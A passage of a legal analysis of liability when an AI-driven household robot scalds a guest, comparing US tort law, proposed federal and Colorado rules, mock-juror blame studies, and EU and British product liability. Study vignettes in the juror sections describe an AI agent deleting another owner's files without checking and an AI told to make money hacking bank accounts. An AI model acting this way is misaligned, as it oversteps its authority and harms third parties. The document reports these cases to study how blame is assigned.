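The reasoning in *Holbrook* weakens this defence. Prodomax built walls to stop people from climbing between zones, and the judge treated the walls as proof that the company had foreseen the climbing. A ban on robot control similarly shows that the developer has thought about that use. The ban would help the developer more if it were enforced, for instance by closing the accounts of robot companies, and very little if the developer's sales staff had helped the integrator set up its account.

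Terms that the robot's owner accepted in an app do not bind Anna either. Alexander and Stegmaier expect such terms to carry less weight in personal injury cases than the companies that write them might hope.

### Proposed and existing rules for developers and deployers

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would settle several of these points. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still with the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk shows that two more senators became cosponsors in March 2026. It does not appear to have advanced since.

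The bill would treat every AI system as a product. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the system, or a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous. Herbosch suggests that Anna might be able to call bad training data a manufacturing defect under current law. She could not do so under the bill, because its definition of design includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the system.

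Under the bill, a deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system for themselves or others. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The integrator might count as a developer anyway, because it designs and produces a robot that contains an AI system. If it counted only as a deployer and had not modified or misused the model in these ways, a court would have to dismiss it from the case when the developer was present and able to pay. Anna could then lose her claim under the bill against the integrator, which left out the heat check.

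Under the rule on modifications, a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers often release downloadable weights so that other companies can fine-tune them, so an integrator's fine-tuning might not count as substantial, however much it changed the robot's behaviour.

Anna's host might also be a deployer, since the definition includes personal use. If the developer were insolvent, the bill would let a court hold a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. Read literally, this could make a private owner pay for a defect in a model that the owner had no way to inspect. The sponsors may not have intended that, and limiting the provision to businesses would be sensible.

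The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to limit liability unreasonably. A court might well refuse to enforce the $60,000 limit in the example above.

Other federal proposals are at an earlier stage. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, which could help someone like Anna. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The Senate draft's effect on Anna would depend on whether it also overrode ordinary state tort claims.

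Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, includes a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. The rule covers discrimination claims over important decisions about people that an automated system has influenced, so it would not apply to a physical injury such as a burn. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

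In those claims, a court divides fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to what each did. According to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), the developer can be held liable only for uses it intended, documented or agreed to in a contract. The law also voids agreements that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the system.

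If a state copied this rule for physical injuries, a developer could avoid liability for Anna's burn by stating in its usage policy that the model was not for robots, even if it knew that robot companies were buying it. Under the component-parts rule, Anna could at least argue that the developer had foreseen this use.

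## Setting the user's and the victim's share and dividing the damages

Both companies could also try to pay less by blaming the owner for the order, or Anna for failing to get out of the way. In most states a jury gives everyone involved a percentage of the fault, and those percentages determine how much of the $400,000 Anna can collect and from whom.

### When an order is careless

The owner is at fault for an order only if a reasonable person in the same position would have given a better one. Ordinary vagueness is often not enough, since robot makers should expect it. The table compares four orders that could have led to Anna's burn. No court has ruled on any of them, so the third column contains estimates.

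| Order | What happens | Owner's likely share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The owner says "bring Anna the empty pot from the table" and the robot brings the boiling one | None, or close to it | The owner could hardly have said it better |
| Ambiguous | The owner says "bring the pot to Anna" | Small to moderate | The wording was ordinary, but the owner knew about both pots |
| Mistaken | The owner says "bring Anna the pot from the stove", forgetting that it is boiling | Large | The robot did as the owner asked |
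| Against a specific warning | The robot announces that one pot is boiling and asks which to bring, and the owner replies "just bring the pot" | Probably the largest | The owner knew of the danger and could have removed it with one word |

The ambiguous order is the hardest to judge. Yao distinguishes between what a person asks an AI system to do and how the system does it. In Anna's case, the host chose the goal and the robot chose the pot. Yao accepts that broad wording can support either side, and would ask whether the system asked the user to approve the harmful step. The robot did not, which favours the host. Any earlier mix-ups the host had seen would count against the host.

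The integrator is still partly liable when the owner gives a mistaken order. A human helper would probably have warned the owner that the pot was boiling, and the missing heat check would have caught the owner's mistake as well as the robot's. The integrator is also partly liable when an owner ignores a warning, if the robot could have refused to carry the pot until it got a proper answer.

Many robots will take orders from anyone in the room. If Anna had asked for "the pot" herself, a jury might add the owner's share of the fault to her own, which would reduce her award.

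### Foreseeable misuse and the duty to supervise

Companies often argue that the injury came from misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend. Most states follow the rule Michigan applied in *Holbrook*, under which misuse defeats a product claim outright only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the maker could have foreseen the misuse, the design has to allow for it, although the jury can still assign part of the fault to the careless user.

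In *Ellsworth v. Sherne Lingerie* (1985), a woman was wearing a nightgown inside out when it came too close to a stove burner and caught fire. Maryland's highest court held that this was not misuse, because a clothing maker should foresee such momentary carelessness. A vague order to a household robot is at least as easy to foresee. Ordering the robot to throw boiling water at a burglar would be much closer to misuse.

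Disabling a safeguard falls somewhere in between. Suppose the robot had a heat sensor and the owner had taped over it. The integrator would have a good misuse argument if the sensor rarely gave false alarms. But if the sensor stopped the robot ten times a day for lukewarm tea, the integrator should have expected owners to tape over it. A rule against this in the manual might even show that the company had foreseen the problem, much as the walls did in *Holbrook*.

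The owner must also supervise the robot with reasonable care. This probably means keeping the robot away from the stove while a toddler is on the kitchen floor and not letting young children give it orders, but it can't mean watching every movement. More supervision is reasonable when the robot is new, has recently made mistakes or is handling something dangerous. A line in the terms of use that requires constant attention is some evidence of what the owner should have done, but a jury may doubt that anyone could follow it.

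### Reducing the award for the victim's own fault

Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator, 20% to the developer, 25% to the owner and 5% to Anna, because she noticed steam rising from the pot and stayed where she was. Under comparative fault, the court reduces her $400,000 in damages by her own percentage, so she loses $20,000 and the others owe her $380,000. The owner's 25% does not reduce her damages, because a guest is not responsible for a host's carelessness.

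States differ most in how they treat a victim with a larger share of the fault. The figures below show what Anna would be owed at three levels of fault. They come from *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer that was last updated in June 2026.

| Rule | Where it generally applies | Anna 5% at fault | Anna 50% at fault | Anna 51% at fault |
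|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | 10 states, including California and New York | $380,000 | $200,000 | $196,000 |
| 50% bar | 10 states, including Colorado and Georgia | $380,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 51% bar | 25 states, including Florida and Texas | $380,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

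South Dakota, the remaining state, lets victims recover only if their own negligence was slight. Two states have recently made their rules stricter for victims. Louisiana replaced pure comparative fault with a 51% bar for accidents on or after 1 January 2026, and New York adopted a similar bar in May for many car-injury lawsuits, though not for a case like Anna's.

The argument for barring recovery above a certain share of fault is that at some point people are responsible for their own injuries. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), counters that any threshold creates a "knife-edge problem", in which someone 49.9% at fault may recover a large sum while someone 50.1% at fault gets nothing.

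The bars are unlikely to affect a guest like Anna, but they could defeat the owner's claim if the robot scalded its owner. Suppose a jury found the owner 50% at fault, the integrator 30% and the developer 20%. Most states with a 51% bar would allow the owner to recover half the loss. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, Minnesota would not, because it compares the victim with each defendant separately and neither company is as much at fault as the owner. The owner would therefore do better in Minnesota if one company had made both the robot and the model and the jury had assigned it the whole 50%.

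Contributory negligence is much harsher, since Anna's 5% share of the fault would defeat her negligence claims completely. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* notes that this defence generally does not apply in strict liability cases. The court in *Ellsworth* took the same view, so in Maryland Anna could lose her claim against the owner and still recover from the companies for a defective design. She could not do so in North Carolina, where a statute extends the defence to product liability.

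### When someone cannot pay

States also differ on who pays when one of the people at fault has no money. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole award from any one liable defendant, which can then ask the others to contribute. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* warns that many defendants assume they would owe only their own percentage until they learn of this rule.

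Suppose Anna's host has no savings and no insurance that covers the burn.

| | Fault | Everyone can pay | Owner cannot pay, several liability | Owner cannot pay, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator pays | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer pays | 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Owner pays | 25% | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Anna collects | | $380,000 | $280,000 | $380,000 |

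In the last column, Anna collects everything from the integrator, which then recovers $80,000 from the developer. She could instead demand the full $380,000 from the developer, even though it was only 20% at fault. That option would be valuable if the integrator were a bankrupt start-up. If neither the integrator nor the owner could pay, several liability would leave her with $80,000.

Some states divide the missing share among everyone who remains. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found that American laws usually do this in proportion to fault. Under one model law, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, the victim also absorbs part of the missing share. The owner's $100,000 would be split 50:20:5 among the integrator, the developer and Anna. The integrator would pay another $66,667 and the developer another $26,667. Anna would lose the remaining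 $6,667 and collect $373,333.

Other states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of fault reaches a threshold. According to *Joint and Several Liability* by ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, Texas does not apply it to defendants less than 51% at fault. The integrator, at 50%, would owe Anna $200,000. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from the owner to the integrator, she could collect the full $380,000 from the integrator.

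In Pennsylvania, a defendant is generally liable for the whole award at 60% of the fault, and a court there has added an employee's share to the employer's to reach that threshold. A court could do the same with an integrator whose remote operator helped cause the burn. If the jury gave the operator 12% and the integrator 50%, the integrator would be liable for the whole award because their combined share would be 62%.

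These rules affect how the companies defend themselves. In a several-liability state, each percentage point of fault they shift to an owner who can't pay saves them $4,000. They can often do this even if Anna hasn't sued the owner, who may be a close friend. The jury in *Benavides* assigned most of the fault to a driver who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla.

### If the accident happens at work

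Suppose Anna works in a hotel kitchen and her manager gives the order. She would receive workers' compensation, which her 5% fault would not reduce, but she usually could not sue the hotel, however careless the manager had been. Exceptions include deliberate injuries, and Texas lets private employers opt out of workers' compensation. A hotel guest burned in the same accident could sue the hotel.

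Anna could still sue the integrator and the developer, and she has good reason to, because workers' compensation does not pay for pain. If she wins, the hotel's insurer can usually take back what it has paid her, so she would not be paid twice for the same loss.

The jury may still think that the hotel was 25% at fault, and states treat that share differently. In a several-liability state that lets the jury count the hotel's share, Anna would collect $280,000 from the two companies, as if the hotel were bankrupt. Utah redistributes the fault of parties that cannot be sued if it totals less than 40%, so the companies would owe her $373,333 there.

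The hotel could still have to pay more than workers' compensation if it promised in the purchase contract to cover the integrator's losses from accidents. Many courts would enforce that promise, at least if the wording was clear.

### What mock jurors do with blame for the AI

All these calculations start with percentages that jurors choose, and jurors may want to blame the robot. Since a robot cannot owe damages, any share of the blame they would give it has to be assigned to another party.

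In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign an AI system's share of the fault when the system cannot legally bear it. Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records. In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI system and the system itself. In the second, they learned that the system could not legally be at fault and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how particular rules would convert their percentages into money, saw the result on a calculator, and gave a final answer.

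The closest case to Anna's involved two business owners who shared a web server. One asked an AI agent to fix his slow restaurant website but didn't mention that the server also held the other owner's files. The agent deleted many of them. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had not checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They blamed it in 37% of records for the server case, compared with 10% for a case about a diet plan that was safe in itself. People who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel pain were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

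In the first phase of a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants each assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant moved all the AI's fault to the company that deployed it. The second kept the other three parties' shares in roughly the same proportions. The third blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share, raising it by 15 percentage points. With a $400,000 loss like Anna's, that increase would cost the victim $60,000.

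The researchers measured this "leakage" in two ways. Under the first, the company should absorb all the AI's fault, and some of it leaked in 71 of 97 records (73%), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Under the other, the fault may be spread proportionally, as the second participant spread it, and it leaked in 26 of 95 records (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against users and victims, because the higher one depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does. That view is reasonable for a defective product but is not the general rule in negligence.

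Learning the legal consequences made little difference. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they raised the proportion of answers on the side of a threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). A few participants seemed to aim for a threshold. One raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the case. Another reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

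Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and contributes to the same injury. If jurors shifted the AI's fault to a user who could not pay, the victim could still collect that user's share from the others. They acknowledge that the rule would not help when jurors shift the fault to the victim, and that it could be expensive for small companies.

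The proposal also covers careless users, so an owner who was 25% at fault could owe Anna the full $380,000 if both companies were bankrupt. Limiting joint liability to businesses would avoid this and still protect Anna from an owner who cannot pay.

The experiment is weaker evidence about robots. All four cases involved software, and only one involved a physical injury. The cases treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so they do not show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and an integrator. Participants worked alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together. Everyone first answered with the AI listed as a possible culprit, and no comparison group answered twice with it still on the list, so some of the shift may just reflect people changing their minds. In a real trial over a defective robot, the judge would tell the jury that the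 seller is responsible for the defect, which would probably reduce the leakage.

### Whether people blame the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

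One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generators, and the instruments the operators relied on were misleading.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish also says she was studying public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

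*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence for her theory. In the study, 250 people were asked about a partly automated car that suddenly signaled its driver to take over just before a crash. Participants recognized that a distracted driver was less able to react, but did not blame the driver any less for it. They rated the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale. Whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had started daydreaming made no significant difference.

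Other studies suggest the opposite. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations. But the study compared two kinds of driver, so it doesn't show who gets the blame when a person and a machine share control. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, which is more directly relevant, reports that participants held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant had been active than when it was switched off.

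In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested a scenario closer to an order given to a robot. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's blame was 47 and the user's was 87. In another version of the harmless request, a language model planned the theft and a separate tool carried it out, and the user's blame fell to 28. The tool also received more blame than the language model, which hints that jurors might blame a robot's body, and so its integrator, more than the model that chose the pot. A criminal hack is very different from a mix-up over two pots, so the numbers themselves may not carry over.

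Elish's theory seems to hold best when the human had an explicit duty to supervise the machine and take over. Anna's host was more like the user who asked for something harmless, so a jury may be fairly lenient, though it would probably still assign the host some blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people assigned some blame even to passengers in fully autonomous cars, perhaps because the passengers had chosen to get in.

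An integrator could make the owner easier to blame by giving them a supervisory role. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which the driver would approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation.

The question-and-heat check that Anna proposes carries the same risk. An owner who approved the wrong pot without looking would seem to have caused the burn. Before assigning that owner most of the fault, a jury should know how many needless questions the robot had already asked, and whether it had said the pot was boiling or only asked permission to continue.

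## Deciding the same case under European Union and British law

If the robot had burned Anna in the European Union, a new law would let her collect her whole award from either company, provided that company's product was defective and caused the burn. She would have to prove the defect but not carelessness, and neither company could reduce what it owed her by blaming her host. British law would give her a similar claim against the integrator but a much less certain one against the developer, because software alone may not count as a product under British law.

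### Which robots the new EU rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules on defective products that date from 1985. It applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules to products supplied after 9 December and kept the old rules only for those supplied before that day, so neither covered a robot first sold on 9 December. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May and changed nothing else.

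EU product law usually applies such dates to each individual unit. A robot sold in November 2026 therefore stays under the 1985 rules, even if the integrator sells an identical one under the new Directive at Christmas. If the November robot downloads a new model in January, Anna might be able to argue that the new Directive applies, because it treats software as a product in its own right and that software would have reached the market after the deadline. No court has considered this argument yet.

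### What counts as a defect

Article 10 requires Anna to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The law is therefore stricter on defendants than negligence but less generous to victims than Vladeck's proposal, which would compensate some of them without proof of a defect.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and Anna would not have to propose an alternative design. Arguing that few people have lived with a household robot would not help the integrator much, because the court asks what people are entitled to expect rather than what they actually expect. The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it.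 It is foreseeable that people will give vague orders to a robot that takes instructions in everyday speech.

A safer design would still be useful evidence. If a heat check costs $25, a judge can more easily decide that a guest is entitled to expect one. But Anna would not lose just because her expert had failed to build and test the safer design, which is why the family in the American coffee-maker case lost.

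The Directive does not separate manufacturing defects from design defects, so it matters much less how a court classifies bad training data. Anna also may not have to find anything unusual about the robot that burned her. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old rules that a court can treat a pacemaker as defective if its production group has an abnormally high risk of failure, even if nobody has found a fault in that particular device. Anna could argue the same about a fleet of robots that share one model. The integrator would reply that one scald per 5,000 robots is not abnormal, and that the pacemaker ruling relied on how vulnerable the patients were.

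### Liability of the developer, the integrator and the importer

The developer's argument that its model is a service rather than a product largely fails in the EU. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), which describes the German bill implementing the Directive, explains that software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions counts as a component. In the bill's example, a self-driving car crashes after its navigation service fails, and both the carmaker and the navigation company are liable.

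Article 8 makes the integrator liable for the whole robot, including a defective model it chose to put in. The developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the robot defective. Under Article 11, the developer has a defence if it proves that the problem came from the robot's design, for instance with replays in which the model rarely picks the boiling pot when given the recommended instructions. In an American court, Anna would have to deal with such a result, but under the Directive the developer has to produce it.

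If the developer had spent months tuning the model with the integrator, American law could help Anna more, because the component-parts rule can make the developer liable even when the model is sound. The Directive has no such provision, so Anna would have to argue that the developer helped develop the robot and therefore counts as one of its manufacturers.

Many humanoid robots come from American and Chinese companies, and a European victim may find it hard to enforce a judgment against them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If there is no importer or representative, Anna can claim against the firm that stored and dispatched the robot. A shop can also become liable if she asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it doesn't do so within a month.

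Companies liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable, and Article 13 does not let them pay the victim less because someone else contributed to the accident. A court may still reduce the award for the victim's own fault. In the earlier example, where Anna was 5% at fault and the owner could not pay, she would collect $280,000 in an American state with several liability. Under the Directive, she could collect $380,000 from either company, which could then seek contributions from the others under national law.

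Under the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla owed $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensation. Under this rule of the Directive, it would have owed the full amount. It would not have owed the $200 million in punitive damages, because the Directive provides only for compensation.

European courts also tend to award much less for pain. The Directive lets each country decide whether to compensate for pain at all, and public health insurance would cover much of Anna's treatment. In most member states, she would probably be awarded far less than $400,000.

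Article 15 stops the companies from using a contract to limit what they owe Anna. The integrator can, however, agree not to pursue a small software firm for the money it pays her. If it had agreed to this, and the firm had fewer than 50 employees and met the EU's financial limits when it released the model, the integrator would have to bear the loss.

### Evidence and presumptions

Courts in many European countries require companies to hand over far less evidence than American courts do. Article 9 gives Anna a right to relevant evidence once she has shown enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets when the evidence is used. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a file of several million readings from the robot's joints.

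This right is narrower than American discovery because it covers only evidence that a defendant holds. If the integrator has the robot's records and the developer has the model's output, Anna has good reason to sue both. During the German debate, the Federal Council, which represents the states, wanted an explicit ban on "fishing expeditions", meaning broad demands for documents in the hope of finding something useful. According to A&O Shearman, the federal government rejected the council's amendments as unnecessary or risky under EU law.

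Article 10 then lets the court presume parts of her case.

| What happened | What the court presumes | Effect on Anna's claim |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Useful if the integrator has the robot's plan and refuses to produce it |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Limited, unless a rule covers how robots interpret orders |
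| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | A defect | Doubtful, because the robot moved smoothly and brought a pot |
| A defective product caused harm typical of that defect | The causal link | Strong, since scalds are typical of a robot that fails to check for heat |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Strong if the records do not reveal why the robot chose the pot |

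The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The Directive's preamble gives a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction, but a robot that delivers the wrong pot is a less obvious case.

The presumption for difficult cases may be the most valuable to victims of AI systems. It could apply to a robot such as Figure's, whose internal goals an investigator cannot simply read. Anna would still have to show that a defect was "likely", which the Directive does not define. The presumption should help most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally must be convinced that a fact is true, a higher standard than the American "more likely than not".

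Suppose again that there is a 41% chance that the model chose the wrong pot and a 59% chance that a tracking fault moved the arm to it. Anna could still win against the integrator, because either fault would be in the integrator's robot. She would probably lose against the developer, because a 41% chance is a weak basis for calling its model the likely cause.

The presumption about typical harm could help Anna if her claim rests on a missing instruction that would have prevented only 43% of the harmful choices. An American court would probably reject that claim on causation. Under the Directive, if the court found the robot defective without the instruction, the integrator would have to show that the defect did not cause the burn. The integrator could use the same replays to argue that the robot would probably have burned her anyway, so the presumption helps claimants most when nobody can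 run good replays.

### Updates, learning and unknowable risks

A company can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. The Directive removes this defence for software that remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes the software of any robot that the integrator can update. The integrator is therefore liable if an update makes the robot unsafe, or if the robot becomes unsafe because the integrator did not supply a necessary safety update.

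This could help Anna if the robot was sold before a better model came out. She could complain that the integrator never sent the new model, and she would not have to prove carelessness, as she probably would in the United States. But a better model does not by itself make the old one defective, so she would need other evidence that the robot had become unsafe, such as reports of earlier scalds.

A&O Shearman writes that German courts could reduce an award if the injured person had not installed a safety update. An owner burned by the robot could therefore receive less, but a guest like Anna would not.

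Under the Directive, courts must take account of a robot's ability to keep learning after the sale. The preamble says that a company that designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. A claim normally expires ten years after the company supplies the product, but A&O Shearman notes that continuous learning could count as a substantial modification, which would restart the ten years.

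Article 11 gives the company a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own ignorance is irrelevant, and the relevant period lasts as long as the company controls the product. The defence would be almost useless in Anna's case because published tests, such as those by Yeke and colleagues, already show the problem.

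The defence would probably fail even if the robot had a well-tested heat sensor that missed the boiling pot through thick steam, because the risk would be known, though impossible to eliminate. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suppliers knew that blood could be infected with hepatitis C but could not detect the infection in individual bags. The English court held that the equivalent defence under the 1985 rules does not cover known risks. Anna would still need to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect a sensor that works through steam. She has a reasonable chance, because the Directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. In most American states she would probably lose this version of the case.

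The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A university laboratory that posts a model's weights for other researchers would probably be exempt, but a company that gives its weights away to attract customers probably would not, since supplying a product for free can still be commercial. A licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta's Llama 3 policy does, also makes it harder to call the software free and open-source. An integrator that sells the model inside a robot is liable for the robot, regardless of who wrote the model.

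### National laws and the rules around them

A directive does not apply directly between private parties, so each country has to write the new rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by 17 August and that eight other countries had published bills. Germany has since written the rules into its law too. The Bundestag, its lower house, passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December.

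Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. If the robot reached the Austrian market before a new law took effect, Anna could ask the court to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the Directive, as far as that law's wording allows. She might also have a claim against the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

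The national laws are supposed to match, but Inside Privacy found several differences in the bills and laws it reviewed:

- Finland's bill has no defence for unknowable risks. Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular industries.
- Denmark's bill makes distributors liable for damage unless they can show that nobody was at fault, including companies further up the supply chain. It also lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from its existing information.
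- Finland's bill does not require defendants to create new documents, and rules out fines as a way of enforcing disclosure.
- Germany and Slovakia left out the special rule that protects small software firms. The German government thought that ordinary contract law already allowed a company to waive its claim.

The Danish rule on documents may matter most in a robot case. The owner's earlier corrections, such as "no, the other one", might be scattered through months of an integrator's logs. A Danish court could order the integrator to compile them into a list, while a Finnish court could only control how the integrator presents what it already has.

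None of these laws makes Anna's host liable, because an owner who only uses a robot does not manufacture or supply it. She would have to sue the host under the country's ordinary law, which often requires fault. In France, however, the Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody even if they were careful.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a person's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *AI and liability* (2026) that the EU has dropped it. The withdrawal matters more for a claim against a careless owner or hotel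 than for Anna's claims against the companies, which the product rules cover.

A separate safety law, the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and space and, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people and communicate what they are about to do. If the robot had announced that it was bringing the boiling pot, Anna's host would have had a chance to stop it. If the integrator had broken a requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court would presume that the robot was defective.

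Anna might not be able to use these requirements, because it is unclear whether they cover a robot whose model does not learn after the sale. The regulation also exempts some household appliances that other EU safety laws cover, so the integrator could argue that it does not apply to a home robot. That argument would be harder to make about a hotel robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July while simplifying the EU's rules on AI, so her lawyer should work from the amended text.

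### Britain's 1987 Act and its difficulty with software

The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* introduced the EU's 1985 rules in Great Britain and remains in force after Brexit. Like the new Directive, it makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

English judges have sometimes ruled against claimants under this test. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a steel hip implant broke about three years after surgery. The High Court considered the implant's risks, benefits and compliance with safety standards, and held that it was not defective. Anna's integrator would rely on that case to argue that one wrong pot does not prove a defect. She could answer that the hip's designer, unlike the integrator, had no $25 fix available.

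The Act covers "goods" and electricity, so it covers a robot but probably not a model that reaches the integrator over the internet. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, addressed the question in a July 2026 statement on AI harms. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce's view is that the Act applies to AI built into physical products such as robots, but probably not to AI that is purely software. Anna could therefore use the Act against the integrator, but to hold the developer liable she would probably have to prove negligence.

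Whether she succeeded would depend on what the developer had sold. The taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable if it causes harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. A model made for planning robots' actions is much closer to a narrowly targeted application. The taskforce also concluded, as A&O Shearman notes, that supplying software updates could support a finding that an application developer had taken on a duty of care.

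The statement, written by leading technology barristers, is not binding, but judges will probably take it seriously because there are so few decisions on AI. Slaughter and May report that, under the statement, a company could be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Like American law, the statement does not treat a robot as an employee whose employer pays for its mistakes.

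It would still help Anna if she worked in a hotel kitchen and her manager gave the order. An American worker in that position usually cannot sue the hotel, but a British employer has a "non-delegable" duty to provide a safe system of work, so it remains responsible even if it hands the task to somebody else. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks an employer is likely to be liable if an AI system causes harm that this duty was meant to prevent, even if the employer was not negligent in allowing the system's use. Most British employers must also carry insurance for injuries to their staff.

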